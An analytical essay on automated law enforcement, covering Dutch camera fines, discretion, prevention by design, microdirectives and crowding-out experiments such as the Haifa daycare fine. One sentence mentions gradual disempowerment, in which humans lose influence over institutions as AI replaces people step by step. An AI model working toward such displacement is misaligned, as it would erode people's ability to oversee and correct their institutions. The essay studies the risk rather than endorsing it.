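# Automated Enforcement and the Human Capacity for Self-Government

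## What automated enforcement is and what it might weaken

Automated enforcement is the use of machines to detect breaches of a rule, decide on them, punish them or make them impossible, with little or no human decision in each case. Speed cameras are the most familiar example. Others include website filters that block forbidden posts, bank software that monitors payments, and programs that calculate a welfare debt and send out the bill. Such systems raise questions of accuracy, fairness and cost. Another question is whether, over time, the people who used to do this work, or who used to obey without it, get worse at judging, excusing, correcting and revising, and whether they could take the work back.

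*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands handled speeding offences before and after a reform. Until 1990, a police officer in a patrol car who noticed a speeding driver pulled the car over and gave a warning, which was often enough. If the driver seemed likely to shrug it off, the officer wrote a ticket, which in law was an offer to avoid a criminal case by paying. If the driver did not pay, the file went to the public prosecutor, who looked at it afresh and usually proposed a higher sum, though sometimes a lower one or nothing at all. The next stage was a judge, who almost always imposed a fine. If the driver ignored that too, in most cases not much happened.

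In the version that followed, a camera photographs the number plate. Police clerks enter the data, and the file goes to the CJIB, the state's central fine-collection agency, where computers generate a penalty notice from it. The agency's staff check addresses and handle payments that the computer cannot process, but they make no legal assessment. The fine for driving 15 km/h too fast is the same whatever the circumstances. An official with the power to judge the case looks at it only if the driver appeals.

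Somebody used to decide each of the following, and in the camera version nobody does:

- whether to stop this car at all
- whether a warning will do
- whether the driver had a reason, had done it before or had put anyone in danger
- whether to prosecute, and what sum to propose
- whether to convict, and with what sanction
- whether an unpaid fine is worth a policeman's visit

Drivers also gained from the change. The 1989 law behind it, which Parliament passed to relieve the justice system, made most speeding a civil matter, with no court appearance or criminal record (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Camera enforcement is now the norm. CJIB's *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2026) counts 7,570,861 traffic fines for 2025, of which 5,494,764 were for speeding. Only 589,281 of the total, or 7.8%, followed a roadside stop. The rest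 were based on a number plate, though not always one caught on camera, since the total includes nearly half a million fines for parking and standing.

### The stages of enforcement

Enforcing a rule takes up to four stages: detection (noticing a possible breach), decision (settling whether it was one and what should follow), penalty and appeal. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar scheme of surveillance, analysis and action to a red-light camera. A sensor detects a car entering the junction on red, a computer looks up the owner of the plate, and a printer produces the ticket. Many such cameras allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, a kind of leniency that whoever set up the camera granted to everyone in advance.

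An agency can automate one stage and leave the others alone. An officer with a radar gun has automated only detection. Newer Dutch cameras spot drivers holding a phone, but a CJIB worker checks each case before the €440 fine goes out, according to IamExpat's *More drivers in the Netherlands receive traffic fines for mobile phone use*. Still, automating one stage creates pressure to change others. Automated detection yields more cases than people can read, which Hartzog and colleagues see as a reason agencies go on to automate the decision as well. Bovens and Zouridis also found that to automate one step, an organisation first has to standardise the steps before it.

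The later stages of enforcement change too. Unpaid Dutch fines once tended to go uncollected, but now two missed payments can bring a fine to 300% of the original sum. The CJIB's outgoing head called this system "out of all proportion" in an interview reported in DutchNews.nl's *Traffic fines have become excessive* (2025). People usually still decide appeals, but the driver spends an evening contesting a notice that cost the agency almost nothing to issue.

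Prevention by design means building a device or system so that nobody can use it to do the forbidden act, instead of punishing the act afterwards. If a car physically cannot exceed the limit, there is no offence to detect, no driver to excuse, no fine to contest and no case to bring before a judge. Drivers who face a penalty can still choose to speed, but prevention removes that choice, and Hartzog and colleagues doubt that people without it still count as law-abiding. Perfect enforcement is the limiting case in which a system catches or prevents every breach. Hartzog thought prevention was the worse of these two forms, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Whether either form would cause moral atrophy, a withering of moral judgment through disuse, is a separate dispute.

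### Discretion and where it goes

The Dutch officer had discretion, which the camera lacks. Hupe (2013) points out in *Dimensions of Discretion* that lawyers and social scientists use the word in several senses. The relevant sense for enforcement is an enforcer's authority to decide whether and how a rule applies to a particular case, including whether to let a breach pass.

The classic account of this discretion is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucrats are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in doing so, such as police officers, teachers, social workers, and judges. Lipsky argues that their daily decisions and routines together are the policy, whatever the legislature wrote. Police officers, for example, must choose whose behaviour to overlook because the statutes cover far more infractions than they could make arrests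 for in a working day. Lipsky thought discretion would survive most attempts to abolish it because many situations are too complicated for written instructions and many tasks call for a response to the particular person. Discretion also supports the workers' self-respect and their clients' belief that someone can help them.

One of his examples shows how discretion can be merciful. New York State introduced mandatory life sentences aimed at drug traffickers, but the law also applied to addicts who had occasionally sold a dose of their methadone. A New York district attorney began charging these addicts with other crimes whose penalties he thought fitted what they had done.

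Lipsky offers less support in the case of speeding, though, because he names traffic duty as work that involves little discretion. The Dutch account suggests it involves rather more, but he is right that discretion comes in degrees, and traffic is probably near the low end. A roadside camera removes less judgment than a program in a welfare office or a courtroom would.

Automated enforcement still involves some human judgment. Bovens and Zouridis describe a shift from street-level to "screen-level" bureaucracy, where officials handle cases through computer templates, and then to "system-level" bureaucracy, where no official handles individual cases. Discretion moves to the people who translate the law into software. They choose the definitions, settle what vague terms mean and decide which databases to connect. The designers who coded the travel-expenses rule of the Dutch student-finance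 law had to choose one interpretation, which an administrative court later rejected. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extended the argument to agencies that use data science to direct their resources and interventions.

An experiment that Hartzog, Conti and two co-authors presented in 2013 shows how much discretion a designer has even with a simple rule. They gave 52 programmers the same driving data and speed limits and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. According to Robohub, the number of tickets varied between programs because some programmers ticketed all speeding and others tolerated small excesses. When asked afterwards, the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, except for one who would if she could build in a back door for herself.

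An officer can decide how lenient to be with each driver, while a programmer makes that decision once for everybody, without having met any of the drivers. Bovens and Zouridis call the resulting danger "digital rigidity," in which the system treats people arbitrarily because it doesn't account for facts that nobody thought to code. Under the old Dutch procedure, a prosecutor could reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but they wrote that the law did not allow this under the new procedure. They proposed hardship clauses, which let citizens bring such facts to a human official.

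Some losses of this kind come from the rules rather than the technology. The old procedure could take account of repeat offenders, but a flat fine cannot, even though a computer could count a driver's earlier offences better than any patrolman. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV calculated that heavier penalties for repeat offenders could save 30 lives a year, DutchNews.nl reports.

Discretion also means that officials can act on prejudice. Bovens and Zouridis report that Dutch officials, when they awarded student grants case by case, gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. They also describe a head of department who saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for university. Lipsky describes Boston housing officials who got round a rule meant to integrate public housing. They coached favoured applicants, mostly elderly white people,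 on how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing.

*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) provides the best recent measurement of racial disparity in speeding enforcement. It used phone location data to determine how fast 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida were driving. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding citation. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago says speed cameras could reduce this disparity, but that the result may not hold outside Lyft or Florida. Anyone who considers the end of officers' discretion a loss has to weigh it against this disparity.

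### Four capacities

"Capacity for self-government" is too loose to test because it covers at least four things, and one of them can weaken while another improves.

Citizens have internalised norms, which are rules they follow because they accept them, whether or not anyone is watching. A driver who slows down past a school on an empty road at night is following one. The worry is that automated enforcement could cause crowding out, in which outside rewards, penalties or controls weaken such a norm. The driver might come to see the fine as the price of speeding and slow down only where there is a camera.

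Officials can keep the legal discretion to excuse people and still lose the skill to use it well. This loss is called deskilling when it happens because a machine does the task and people no longer practice it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can do damage sooner. Dutch research cited by Bovens and Zouridis found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. It also found that most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. If this holds generally, partly automating a decision may be worse than automating it fully or not at all.

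An institution's enforcement capacity is the trained people, skills, records, money and legal powers it needs to enforce a rule without the machine. The CJIB has never had people to judge speeding cases. Without its computers, officers, prosecutors and judges would again face the caseload that the 1989 law was meant to spare them. The Dutch police can still stop drivers themselves, however. Fines after roadside stops rose from 510,420 in 2024 to 589,281 in 2025. In a statement carried in Security Management's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025*, the justice ministry attributes the rise to a deliberate police effort.

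Finally, the public has the power to revise a rule or to reclaim its enforcement. Reclaiming enforcement from an automated system requires both the authority to switch the system off and the capacity to do the work afterwards. A parliament may have the authority but lack the capacity. It may also never notice when to use either. Bovens and Zouridis observe that Dutch politicians approved the changes in the law and the spending on computers, but that nobody ever explicitly debated whether the whole transformation was desirable. Writers on AI call the larger-scale version of this pattern gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over institutions as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden takeover.

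### The withdrawal test

Compliance while a machine is running is weak evidence of any of these capacities, because the machine may be the only reason people comply. The withdrawal test compares behaviour before automation, during it and after its removal. If compliance stays high after removal, this suggests that a habit has formed. If it returns to its old level, this means that people depended on the machine but are no worse than they were before. A fall below the old level counts as erosion.

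Suppose three towns put up speed cameras and later take them down, and someone measures the percentage of drivers who keep to the limit.

| Town | Before | During | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95 | 90 | Habit |
| B | 60 | 95 | 60 | Dependence without erosion |
| C | 75 | 95 | 60 | Erosion |

An observer who arrived in B and C when the cameras were already up would record the same figures in both places, with 95 percent of drivers keeping to the limit under the cameras and 60 percent without them. The 35-point fall shows that the cameras had been holding speeds down. To tell whether drivers are worse than they used to be, the observer would also need to know how many kept to the limit before the cameras. In B that share was 60 percent, so compliance has returned to its earlier level. In C it was 75 percent, so 15 drivers in every hundred who once kept to the limit unaided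 no longer do.

Even with all three numbers, the test can mislead. If driving got worse everywhere in those years, the decline in C may have nothing to do with cameras, so C should be compared with the same measurement in a similar town that never had them. Drivers who have not noticed that the cameras are gone will keep driving as if they were there, so the first few weeks are a poor guide. The measurements must also come from something other than the enforcement system. Dutch speeding fines fell by almost half a million in 2025, but Security Management reports that the ministry attributed this partly to the authorities replacing equipment, so the drop is not evidence that drivers committed half a million fewer offences.

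High compliance after enforcement is removed is also ambiguous. Drivers may have internalised the norm, which requires accepting the rule, or they may keep to the limit only out of routine.

The same test works for officials, who can decide a batch of cases without the software, and for an agency, which can try working by hand for a week, as long as someone recorded how well each did before. The public's power to revise a rule has no equally simple test, so researchers have to look for places where people tried to change or reclaim an automated system and see how much they achieved.

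## The argument that perfect compliance weakens judgment and reform

Legal scholars who oppose perfect enforcement mostly accept that it would reduce lawbreaking, but they worry about its other effects. Some argue that people lose their moral judgment if they never have to choose whether to comply. Others argue that law improves because people break it and officials sometimes let them, so a law that nobody can break stays as it is, whether good or bad. The two arguments rest on different facts, and either could be right without the other.

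### Judgment without practice

In steps, the argument about judgment runs as follows:

1. Moral judgment is a skill, and people keep it by using it.
2. Everyday compliance, which includes working out what a rule requires and deciding to follow it, gives people much of that practice.
3. Perfect enforcement takes the practice away, either by telling people exactly what to do or by making anything else impossible.
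4. People do not get the practice somewhere else instead.
5. Their moral judgment therefore weakens.

In *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue*, Kerr (2010) applied this idea to digital locks, such as software that stops people from copying a song. Kerr argued that using such locks everywhere could make it harder for people to cultivate moral virtue. For example, someone who has never been able to copy a song illegally has never had to decide against it.

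An older complaint sounds similar to Kerr's. Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, opens with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which a doctor uses aversion therapy on a teenage thug. The chaplain objects that the boy has stopped doing wrong but is no longer "a creature capable of moral choice." The chaplain's claim is about what good behaviour is worth when nobody chose it, which no experiment could refute, whereas Kerr's prediction about what happens to people could turn out to be false.

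*Inducing Moral Deliberation* (Shiffrin 2010) gives the most detailed account of how law might exercise people's judgment, though it is not about machines. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a 30 mph limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. They usually regard the vagueness of standards as a drawback they accept for the sake of flexibility. Shiffrin thinks the vagueness is often a virtue, because people cannot follow a standard by rote and have to ask themselves whether they are taking due care or treating others fairly. She considers this deliberation good for their moral health and for democracy.

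Shiffrin's main example is Shared Space, a road design movement founded by Hans Monderman. Monderman believed that traffic rules were causing drivers to lose their ability to be considerate. Designers in European villages took out road markings, signs and humps, after which traffic slowed and accidents became less severe. She reports similar results from busier places, including parts of London, where planners removed kerbs, cycle lanes and even traffic lights. Her sources are largely newspaper reports and people who promote Shared Space, so the safety claims deserve some caution.

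Even if they are accurate, they are hard to reconcile with the idea of atrophy. The drivers in those villages had obeyed signs for years. If that had destroyed their ability to look out for other people, removing the signs should have caused crashes. But the drivers coped, which suggests that the ability had been idle rather than lost. Shiffrin warns, however, that a sudden or occasional switch from rules to standards might work badly among people who depend on rules.

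Sheppard, in *Calculating the Standard Error*, replied to her that a clear rule can provoke more moral thought than a vague standard if it conflicts with some other norm. One example, from Custers's *The right to break the law?* (2023), is a driver who is speeding because his wife's waters have just broken. He knows the limit and has to decide whether getting to the hospital matters more. A speed camera leaves him that decision, although he may have to go to court to get the fine cancelled, whereas a device that holds the car to the limit takes it away. So if Sheppard is right, preventing violations by design removes far more practice in moral thinking than punishing them does.

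Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, also thinks prevention goes further than older methods. A driver still has to slow down for a speed bump himself, and can refuse if he is willing to damage his car. A control module that slows the car by itself leaves him nothing to do. Günther fears that if machines ensured all compliance, people would no longer need to hold one another responsible for understanding rules and choosing to follow them. The skills behind that responsibility would wither. Citizens use the same skills to criticise laws, so Günther expects reform to suffer too.

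He admits, however, that it would be hard to argue in public against the aim of a chip that enforces the speed limit or stops a drunk driver from starting the car. He calls the whole matter one of degree but does not say how much automation would be too much. This makes his prediction hard to test, because a defender could always reply that a society whose citizens still judge well has not automated enough yet.

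### A speed limit for one driver

The legal scholars Casey and Niblett described an extreme version of automated law in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They proposed the term "microdirective" for an instruction that a machine calculates for one person in one situation. Their example, which Günther quotes, is a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour, set at 3:27 on a wet Tuesday afternoon for a motorist with twelve years' driving experience. The legislature would set only a goal, such as safe and smooth traffic. A system would combine that goal with data on the weather, the place and the driver's age, experience and accident record, then send the driver a speed limit and update it whenever conditions changed.

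Microdirectives are attractive because lawmakers would no longer have to choose between rules, which are clear but fit some cases badly, and standards, which fit better but leave people unsure what the law requires. A microdirective is clear and also fits the case, so the citizen, as Casey and Niblett put it, "just obeys a simple directive." Shiffrin, however, thinks the uncertainty that standards create is useful.

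Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, think automated copyright notices are already microdirectives. Software finds a particular file and sends a particular recipient an order to remove it or prove that it does not infringe. They worry about how anyone could challenge such an order in court if even the system's designers could not explain it.

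Günther raises a different objection, about solidarity. Under a general speed limit of 50, a driver who finds it too low knows that everyone else faces the same limit, and they can complain together. With microdirectives, she knows only her own limit, while the state knows everyone's. Günther predicts a "complete breakdown of solidarity" because citizens could no longer imagine themselves in one another's position.

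This probably goes too far, because secrecy isolates the driver more than personalisation does. Income tax bills also differ from person to person, yet taxpayers organise over them because the rates are public. A government could publish its formula for speed limits too. But if the formula had hundreds of inputs and kept changing as new data came in, few people could discuss it even after reading it, so part of Günther's objection still holds.

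### Reform through lawbreaking

The argument about reform has a similar structure:

1. Some laws are unjust or out of date, and legislatures are often slow to notice.
2. Breaches, official leniency and open disobedience help to show which laws these are.
3. Perfect enforcement puts an end to all three.
4. Elections, courts and public debate do not fully make up for the loss.
5. Bad laws therefore last longer.

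Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, warned that perfect enforcement would make it harder for society to build momentum for changing unjust or unwise laws. Custers compares legal change to evolution. A species adapts because its members vary and some variants survive better than others. In law, he argues, breaches and lax enforcement supply the variation, and legislators and courts select among the variants. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 80s, and many of them, including Canada, Denmark and Ireland, have since repealed those laws. Custers also cites apartheid South Africa, where the procedures for changing the law were as unfair as the law itself. In such cases, he says, disobedience is often needed before the people who suffer under a law are included in negotiations.

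The blasphemy example is weaker than it looks because the end of enforcement may not have caused the repeal that followed. Prosecutors may have lost interest in blasphemy because the public already had. In that case, the change in public opinion explains both the end of enforcement and the repeal.

In *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?*, Thomas suggests how lax enforcement could change public opinion. Many Americans could try marijuana without being punished and judge for themselves how harmful it was. Support for legalising it rose from 12 percent in 1969 to more than half. Once police paid less attention to sodomy laws, gay couples could more easily live together, and other people got used to them. Thomas says only that lax enforcement "likely played a part" in the shift on drugs, which is about as much as the evidence allows, since much else changed in those decades.

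Thomas distinguishes this quiet lawbreaking from civil disobedience, in which people break a law publicly and accept the penalty. A system that caught and punished everyone would end quiet lawbreaking but not civil disobedience, because protesters expect to be arrested. A system that made the act impossible would end both. Henry David Thoreau, whom Hartzog and colleagues cite, went to jail for refusing to pay a tax. He could not have refused if the state had been able to take the money straight from his bank account.

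Michael Rich, another legal scholar, calls such preventive systems "impossibility structures" in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013). In passages that Hartzog and colleagues quote, Rich treats drunk driving as the easiest crime to make impossible, because it does severe harm and is defined by a blood alcohol level that a car could measure. He still expects complicated constitutional, legal and policy problems. But the reform argument has little force here, because hardly anyone expects the ban on drunk driving to look unjust in fifty years. The argument matters for laws that a society may be wrong about, and nobody can say in advance which laws those are.

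Thomas concludes that the state has a duty not to enforce its laws maximally, meaning at some very high rate, although other duties can outweigh this one. Slower reform is one of his six reasons. He also argues that maximal enforcement:

- wastes money
- oppresses people
- weakens their better reasons for obeying, a claim that experiments on crowding out can test
- falls hardest on people who are already disadvantaged
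- treats every citizen as a would-be criminal

An obvious answer is to repeal the petty laws and enforce the rest fully. Thomas imagines a Core City, which fully enforces a short list of laws against serious crimes, and a Broad Society, which has too many laws and enforces them loosely. He prefers Broad Society, but he admits that some of his objections to full enforcement are weaker when the crime is murder.

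### Inefficiency on purpose

To address these worries, Hartzog and colleagues argue that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep a proportionate amount of human work and unpredictability at another. They reason that legislators wrote most existing laws assuming that enforcement would be slow and expensive. In one of their experiments, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets on a one-hour trip along a commuting route with at most two police cars on it.

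Proposals for keeping enforcement inefficient include having people review what the machines find, legally requiring officials to get authorisation first, as they must for wiretaps, and leaving citizens free to use some countermeasures against surveillance. Iowa City drafted an ordinance that banned automated traffic tickets unless an officer was present, saw the offence and issued the ticket in person. In Modesto, California, police officer Steve Silva spent a few hours each day checking about 40 possible red-light violations and rejected around 20 percent of them.

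Silva rejected cases mostly because the photograph was bad, he could not identify the driver, or a vehicle blocked the view of the line. He was therefore mainly checking accuracy, with some leniency in close cases. A photograph does not show whether a driver had a good excuse. Hartzog and colleagues also give no way to calculate how much inefficiency is proportionate. They acknowledge that police discretion brings prejudice, and the Florida data on Lyft drivers suggest that the harm from it is substantial.

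Custers makes a more precise proposal, in which officers could let a breach pass but would have to explain why, and software could record these exceptions so that similar cases get similar treatment. He rejects the idea that citizens have a right to break the law, calling it a contradiction in terms. His proposal seems better than inefficiency for its own sake, because it preserves judgment and leaves a record that others can check for bias. But it would do little for people who break the law quietly. The gay couples in Thomas's example needed the police not to look, and an officer's written explanation for letting them go would have helped them much less.

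### The case for automation

All these proposals treat official leniency as something worth having. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that leniency is also a form of power over people, and that a free and equal society should want less of it. They draw on neo-republicanism, a political philosophy that defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, whether or not he does so. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because she depends on his staying kind. A driver stopped by police is in a much milder version of this position, since the officer may let her off and she has reason to be polite to win his goodwill.

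The philosopher Philip Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Nobody has to defer to a speed camera, which has no moods or interests. Sparks and Jayaram argue that even if the machine merely carries out its designers' will, people are better off under a general decision made in advance than under an official's choice in their particular case, because they know what to expect and need not seek anyone's favour.

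They do require that the people's representatives or their delegates introduce the system, that citizens be able to contest its decisions, and that it weigh only factors everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm could fail all three requirements. A speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour might too, if nobody could explain it.

This reply is powerful because it is compatible with every factual claim in the reform argument. Even if leniency does help bad laws disappear, the people who receive it still depend on an official's goodwill, and others never receive it. Thomas himself notes that attitudes to drugs changed most among college-educated white Americans, who could break the law with little risk. Meanwhile, courts convicted young Black men at disproportionate rates, although drug use differs little between racial groups.

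Sparks and Jayaram have one serious doubt about their own argument. A person sentenced by a machine has nobody to blame, and the machine's designer can say she never foresaw the situation. They suspect that a community is democratic partly because its officials can be blamed, but they are not sure how much this matters. Their conditions for accepting automation also depend on citizens' judgment, since people who cannot tell that a rule has misfired will not contest the decision. If Kerr and Günther are right about atrophy, automation could slowly weaken the judgment that helped make it acceptable.

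Another reply is that strict enforcement gets rid of bad laws faster. US President Ulysses Grant made this claim in his first inaugural address in 1869. On this view, lax enforcement protects bad laws by sparing the people with the influence to change them. If police had arrested well-off students for marijuana as often as they arrested young Black men, the students' parents might have had the law changed decades earlier. Thomas doubts that maximal enforcement would reach the privileged equally, because they are harder to catch and can afford to fight charges. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, stayed out of prison for nearly five years after her indictment for fraud. But this objection is weaker for machines such as speed cameras, which photograph number plates regardless of the driver's wealth.

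Traffic cameras offer a small test of Grant's theory, and the results give it little support. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a vote on red-light cameras, and 59 percent of voters supported a ban, Hartzog and colleagues report. When Iowa's senate backed a statewide ban on traffic cameras in 2018, supporters argued that speeding drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with it, according to Custers. Strict enforcement provoked a political response in both places, but people opposed the cameras, not the traffic rules, though admittedly the rule against running red lights is not a bad law.

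Strict enforcement can expose a bad law only if people notice the enforcement. Fines annoy people and bring some of them to court. But Custers points out that under prevention by design, people often do not realise that a technology is steering them or know whom to challenge.

Another reply is that when machines make small choices for people, they can use their judgment elsewhere. Shiffrin accepts that everyone benefits from a fixed rule about which side of the road to drive on, because nobody has to work it out on the spot. This rule probably hasn't made drivers morally worse. Likewise, a driver whose car keeps to the speed limit may have more attention left for cyclists. The reply is plausible for a single device but less so for microdirectives, which Casey and Niblett imagine covering every situation, because people would then have few chances left to use their judgment.

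### Evidence that would count against the arguments

Nobody disputes that some laws are unjust, and whether forced good behaviour deserves credit is not a question of fact. The other premises are at least partly empirical.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Moral judgment weakens without use | People who have lived under tight rules for years handle unfamiliar situations as well as people who have not |
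| Everyday compliance exercises judgment | People keep to most rules out of habit, without thinking about them |
| People do not get the practice elsewhere | Drivers whose cars enforce the limit become more considerate towards cyclists and pedestrians |
| Perfect enforcement ends breaches and leniency | People keep finding ways round the machines, or officials keep cancelling penalties |
| Breaches and leniency help to reform bad laws | Opinion turns against laws before enforcement slackens, or legislatures repeal strictly enforced bad laws sooner |
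| Elections, courts and debate cannot make up for the loss | Places with automated enforcement revise the laws concerned as readily as similar places without it |

The claim that everyday compliance exercises judgment is probably the most vulnerable part of the argument. Günther himself observes that people obey traffic lights almost automatically once they have learned the rule, so automated enforcement would deprive drivers of little practice. Police officers and welfare officials, however, judge cases as a large part of their work. If automation does weaken judgment, they are likely to lose more of it than drivers.

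## Experiments on what remains when enforcement is withdrawn

One of Thomas's objections to maximal enforcement is that it weakens people's better reasons for obeying. Economists and psychologists have tested versions of this claim since the 1970s by adding a penalty or a reward and watching what people do. In a few cases they then take it away, which makes the withdrawal test possible. If enforcement crowds out better reasons for obeying, compliance should erode. But enforcement may have the opposite effect, by showing people what others think is right or by forming a habit that outlasts the penalty. Experiments support both predictions.

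### Fines for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports one of the most cited field experiments on crowding out. The researchers counted late pickups at ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The parents' contract set no penalty for this. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (then about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. They cancelled it at the start of week 17. The other four centres never had a fine.

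Averaging the weekly counts gives these numbers of late pickups per centre per week:

| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | Fine in force, after numbers settled (weeks 9–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

By the withdrawal test this is erosion, but an unusual kind, because compliance got worse while the fine was still in force. Four weeks is also a short time to see whether the earlier punctuality would return.

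Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot show which is right. One, which is crowding out in the strict sense, is that the parents had treated the teacher's patience as a favour, which a decent person does not exploit. On this account, the fine turned the favour into a service with a price, and people buy as much of a service as suits them. When the price fell to zero, the parents still saw it as a service: "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

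The other explanation is that parents learned something from the fine, which requires no change in their conscience. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often. For all they knew, the centre might refuse to keep the child. They inferred from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and cancelling it could not make them forget this. In that case, the parents had been cautious rather than considerate, and they stopped being cautious. A driver who learns that speeding always costs the same sum may draw a similar conclusion.

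Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) tried to isolate the price explanation in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*. They paid people in advance to do some work. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants owed nothing for breaking the agreement, some owed the partner a small fine, and some owed a fine in proportion to the extra work. On average, all three groups did the same amount of work, but the fines made pro-social participants less reliable and selfish ones more reliable.

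In a fourth version, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so nobody could see it as paying the partner for the trouble. This fine made pro-social people more reliable. A speeding fine is similar, since it goes to the state and not to the people the driver put at risk. If the result carries over, people should be less likely to treat traffic fines as prices than they would compensation. The Haifa fine does not quite fit this pattern, because it went to the owner of the centre and not to the teacher who had stayed late.

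A French town got the opposite result from Haifa with a similar fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which began charging parents for late pickups at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell by almost 40 percent, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin give three reasons for the difference. The town designed the scheme with a working group that included parents, it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and it made the fine rise with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with exclusion of the child as a last resort.

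The town did all this at once, so nobody can tell which part mattered. If the Haifa parents had learned that nothing worse than a fine could happen to them, the threat of exclusion alone would be enough to explain the result. Parents in Asnières were also late for only about 0.6 percent of pickups before the fine, while the Haifa counts work out to nearly 5 percent, so the French norm may have been stronger to begin with. The fine was in force in 2013, so that year's figures don't show what parents would do without it.

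### Cooperation after the sanctions end

In a public goods game, each member of a small group decides how many of their points to keep and how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. In a group of four, a player who puts in ten points gets only five back from that contribution, so each player always ends up with the most by keeping everything. But if all four put in everything, they all double their points. Researchers like the game because they can switch a penalty for free-riding on and off.

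In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder and colleagues (2006) devised a design called "Removing The Sanction" and used it in three experiments. People who had played under a sanction trusted the rest of their group less than people who had not. The proposed explanation is that a player who sees others contribute under threat of a penalty attributes their behaviour to it. She therefore expects them to stop when the penalty is removed, and withholds her own contribution to avoid being the only contributor. Her own attitude to sharing need not have changed.

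The effect on behaviour was less consistent than the effect on trust. Mulder and colleagues report that the sanction undermined cooperation where trust was initially high. According to Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, cooperation after the sanction was removed was otherwise no lower than in groups that had never had one. They suspected this was because players had received no feedback about one another's choices, so they ran two experiments that provided it.

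The first experiment involved 160 students in Hong Kong, in groups of four. Some groups played five rounds with either a bonus for the highest contributor or a deduction for anyone who gave less than half of their points, then five rounds with neither. Their average contribution fell from 5.55 points out of ten to 3.86. Groups that had never had a bonus or a deduction averaged 5.34 in the last five rounds. This large gap suggests that the incentives eroded students' willingness to contribute without them.

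The second experiment, with 128 students in the United States, added a stage before the sanctions. Participants imagined that they worked from home and had to divide ten hours a day between their own projects and a shared one. In the second "week," some groups got a bonus or a fine, and others got an email from a supervisor who appealed to their sense of responsibility. These are the average hours they gave to the shared project:

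| Condition | Week 1 (before) | Week 2 (during) | Week 3 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus or fine | 4.45 | 6.04 | 3.07 |
| Moral appeal | 5.34 | 6.28 | 5.01 |
| Neither | 4.89 | 4.58 | 3.03 |

Chen and colleagues count the drop from 4.45 to 3.07 as partial support for their view that sanctions damage cooperation. This is hard to accept, because groups that never had a sanction ended up in the same place (bottom row). People in these games tend to give less over time. Compared with those groups, the sanctioned groups lost only their temporary gain, so the drop alone proves little, as in the imaginary town C.

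Trust was lower under sanctions in the second experiment, averaging 2.98 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.34 in the groups that had neither treatment and 3.72 after the appeal. The appeal's effect also seemed to last longer, but with eight groups in that condition, its advantage over no treatment in the third week was only marginally significant.

Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found that people who already had a sanctioning system supported it strongly, whatever they learned about how well the group was doing. Having the system also made them more pessimistic about what the group could achieve together. Mulder and colleagues suggest that installing such a system can create the need for it. If that is right, a public could retain every skill it needs to live without some form of enforcement and still vote to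 keep it, because people no longer believed their neighbours would behave.

### Enforcement that spreads cooperation

Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, obtained the opposite result with the same kind of game. Their groups of four played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds. In some groups, anyone who contributed less than a set minimum to one of the games lost all their income from that game for the round. The other game had no such rule. If enforcement crowds out willingness to cooperate, contributions to the unregulated game should have fallen.

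Contributions rose in both games compared with groups that had no rule in either, and the increase in the unregulated game was about 30 to 40 percent as large as the increase in the regulated one. Everyone then played a single round with no rule. People who had played under the rule still contributed more, both with their old partners and with strangers. They also expected more of others and were more willing to match what others gave. So trust rose in this experiment, whereas Mulder and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that it fell.

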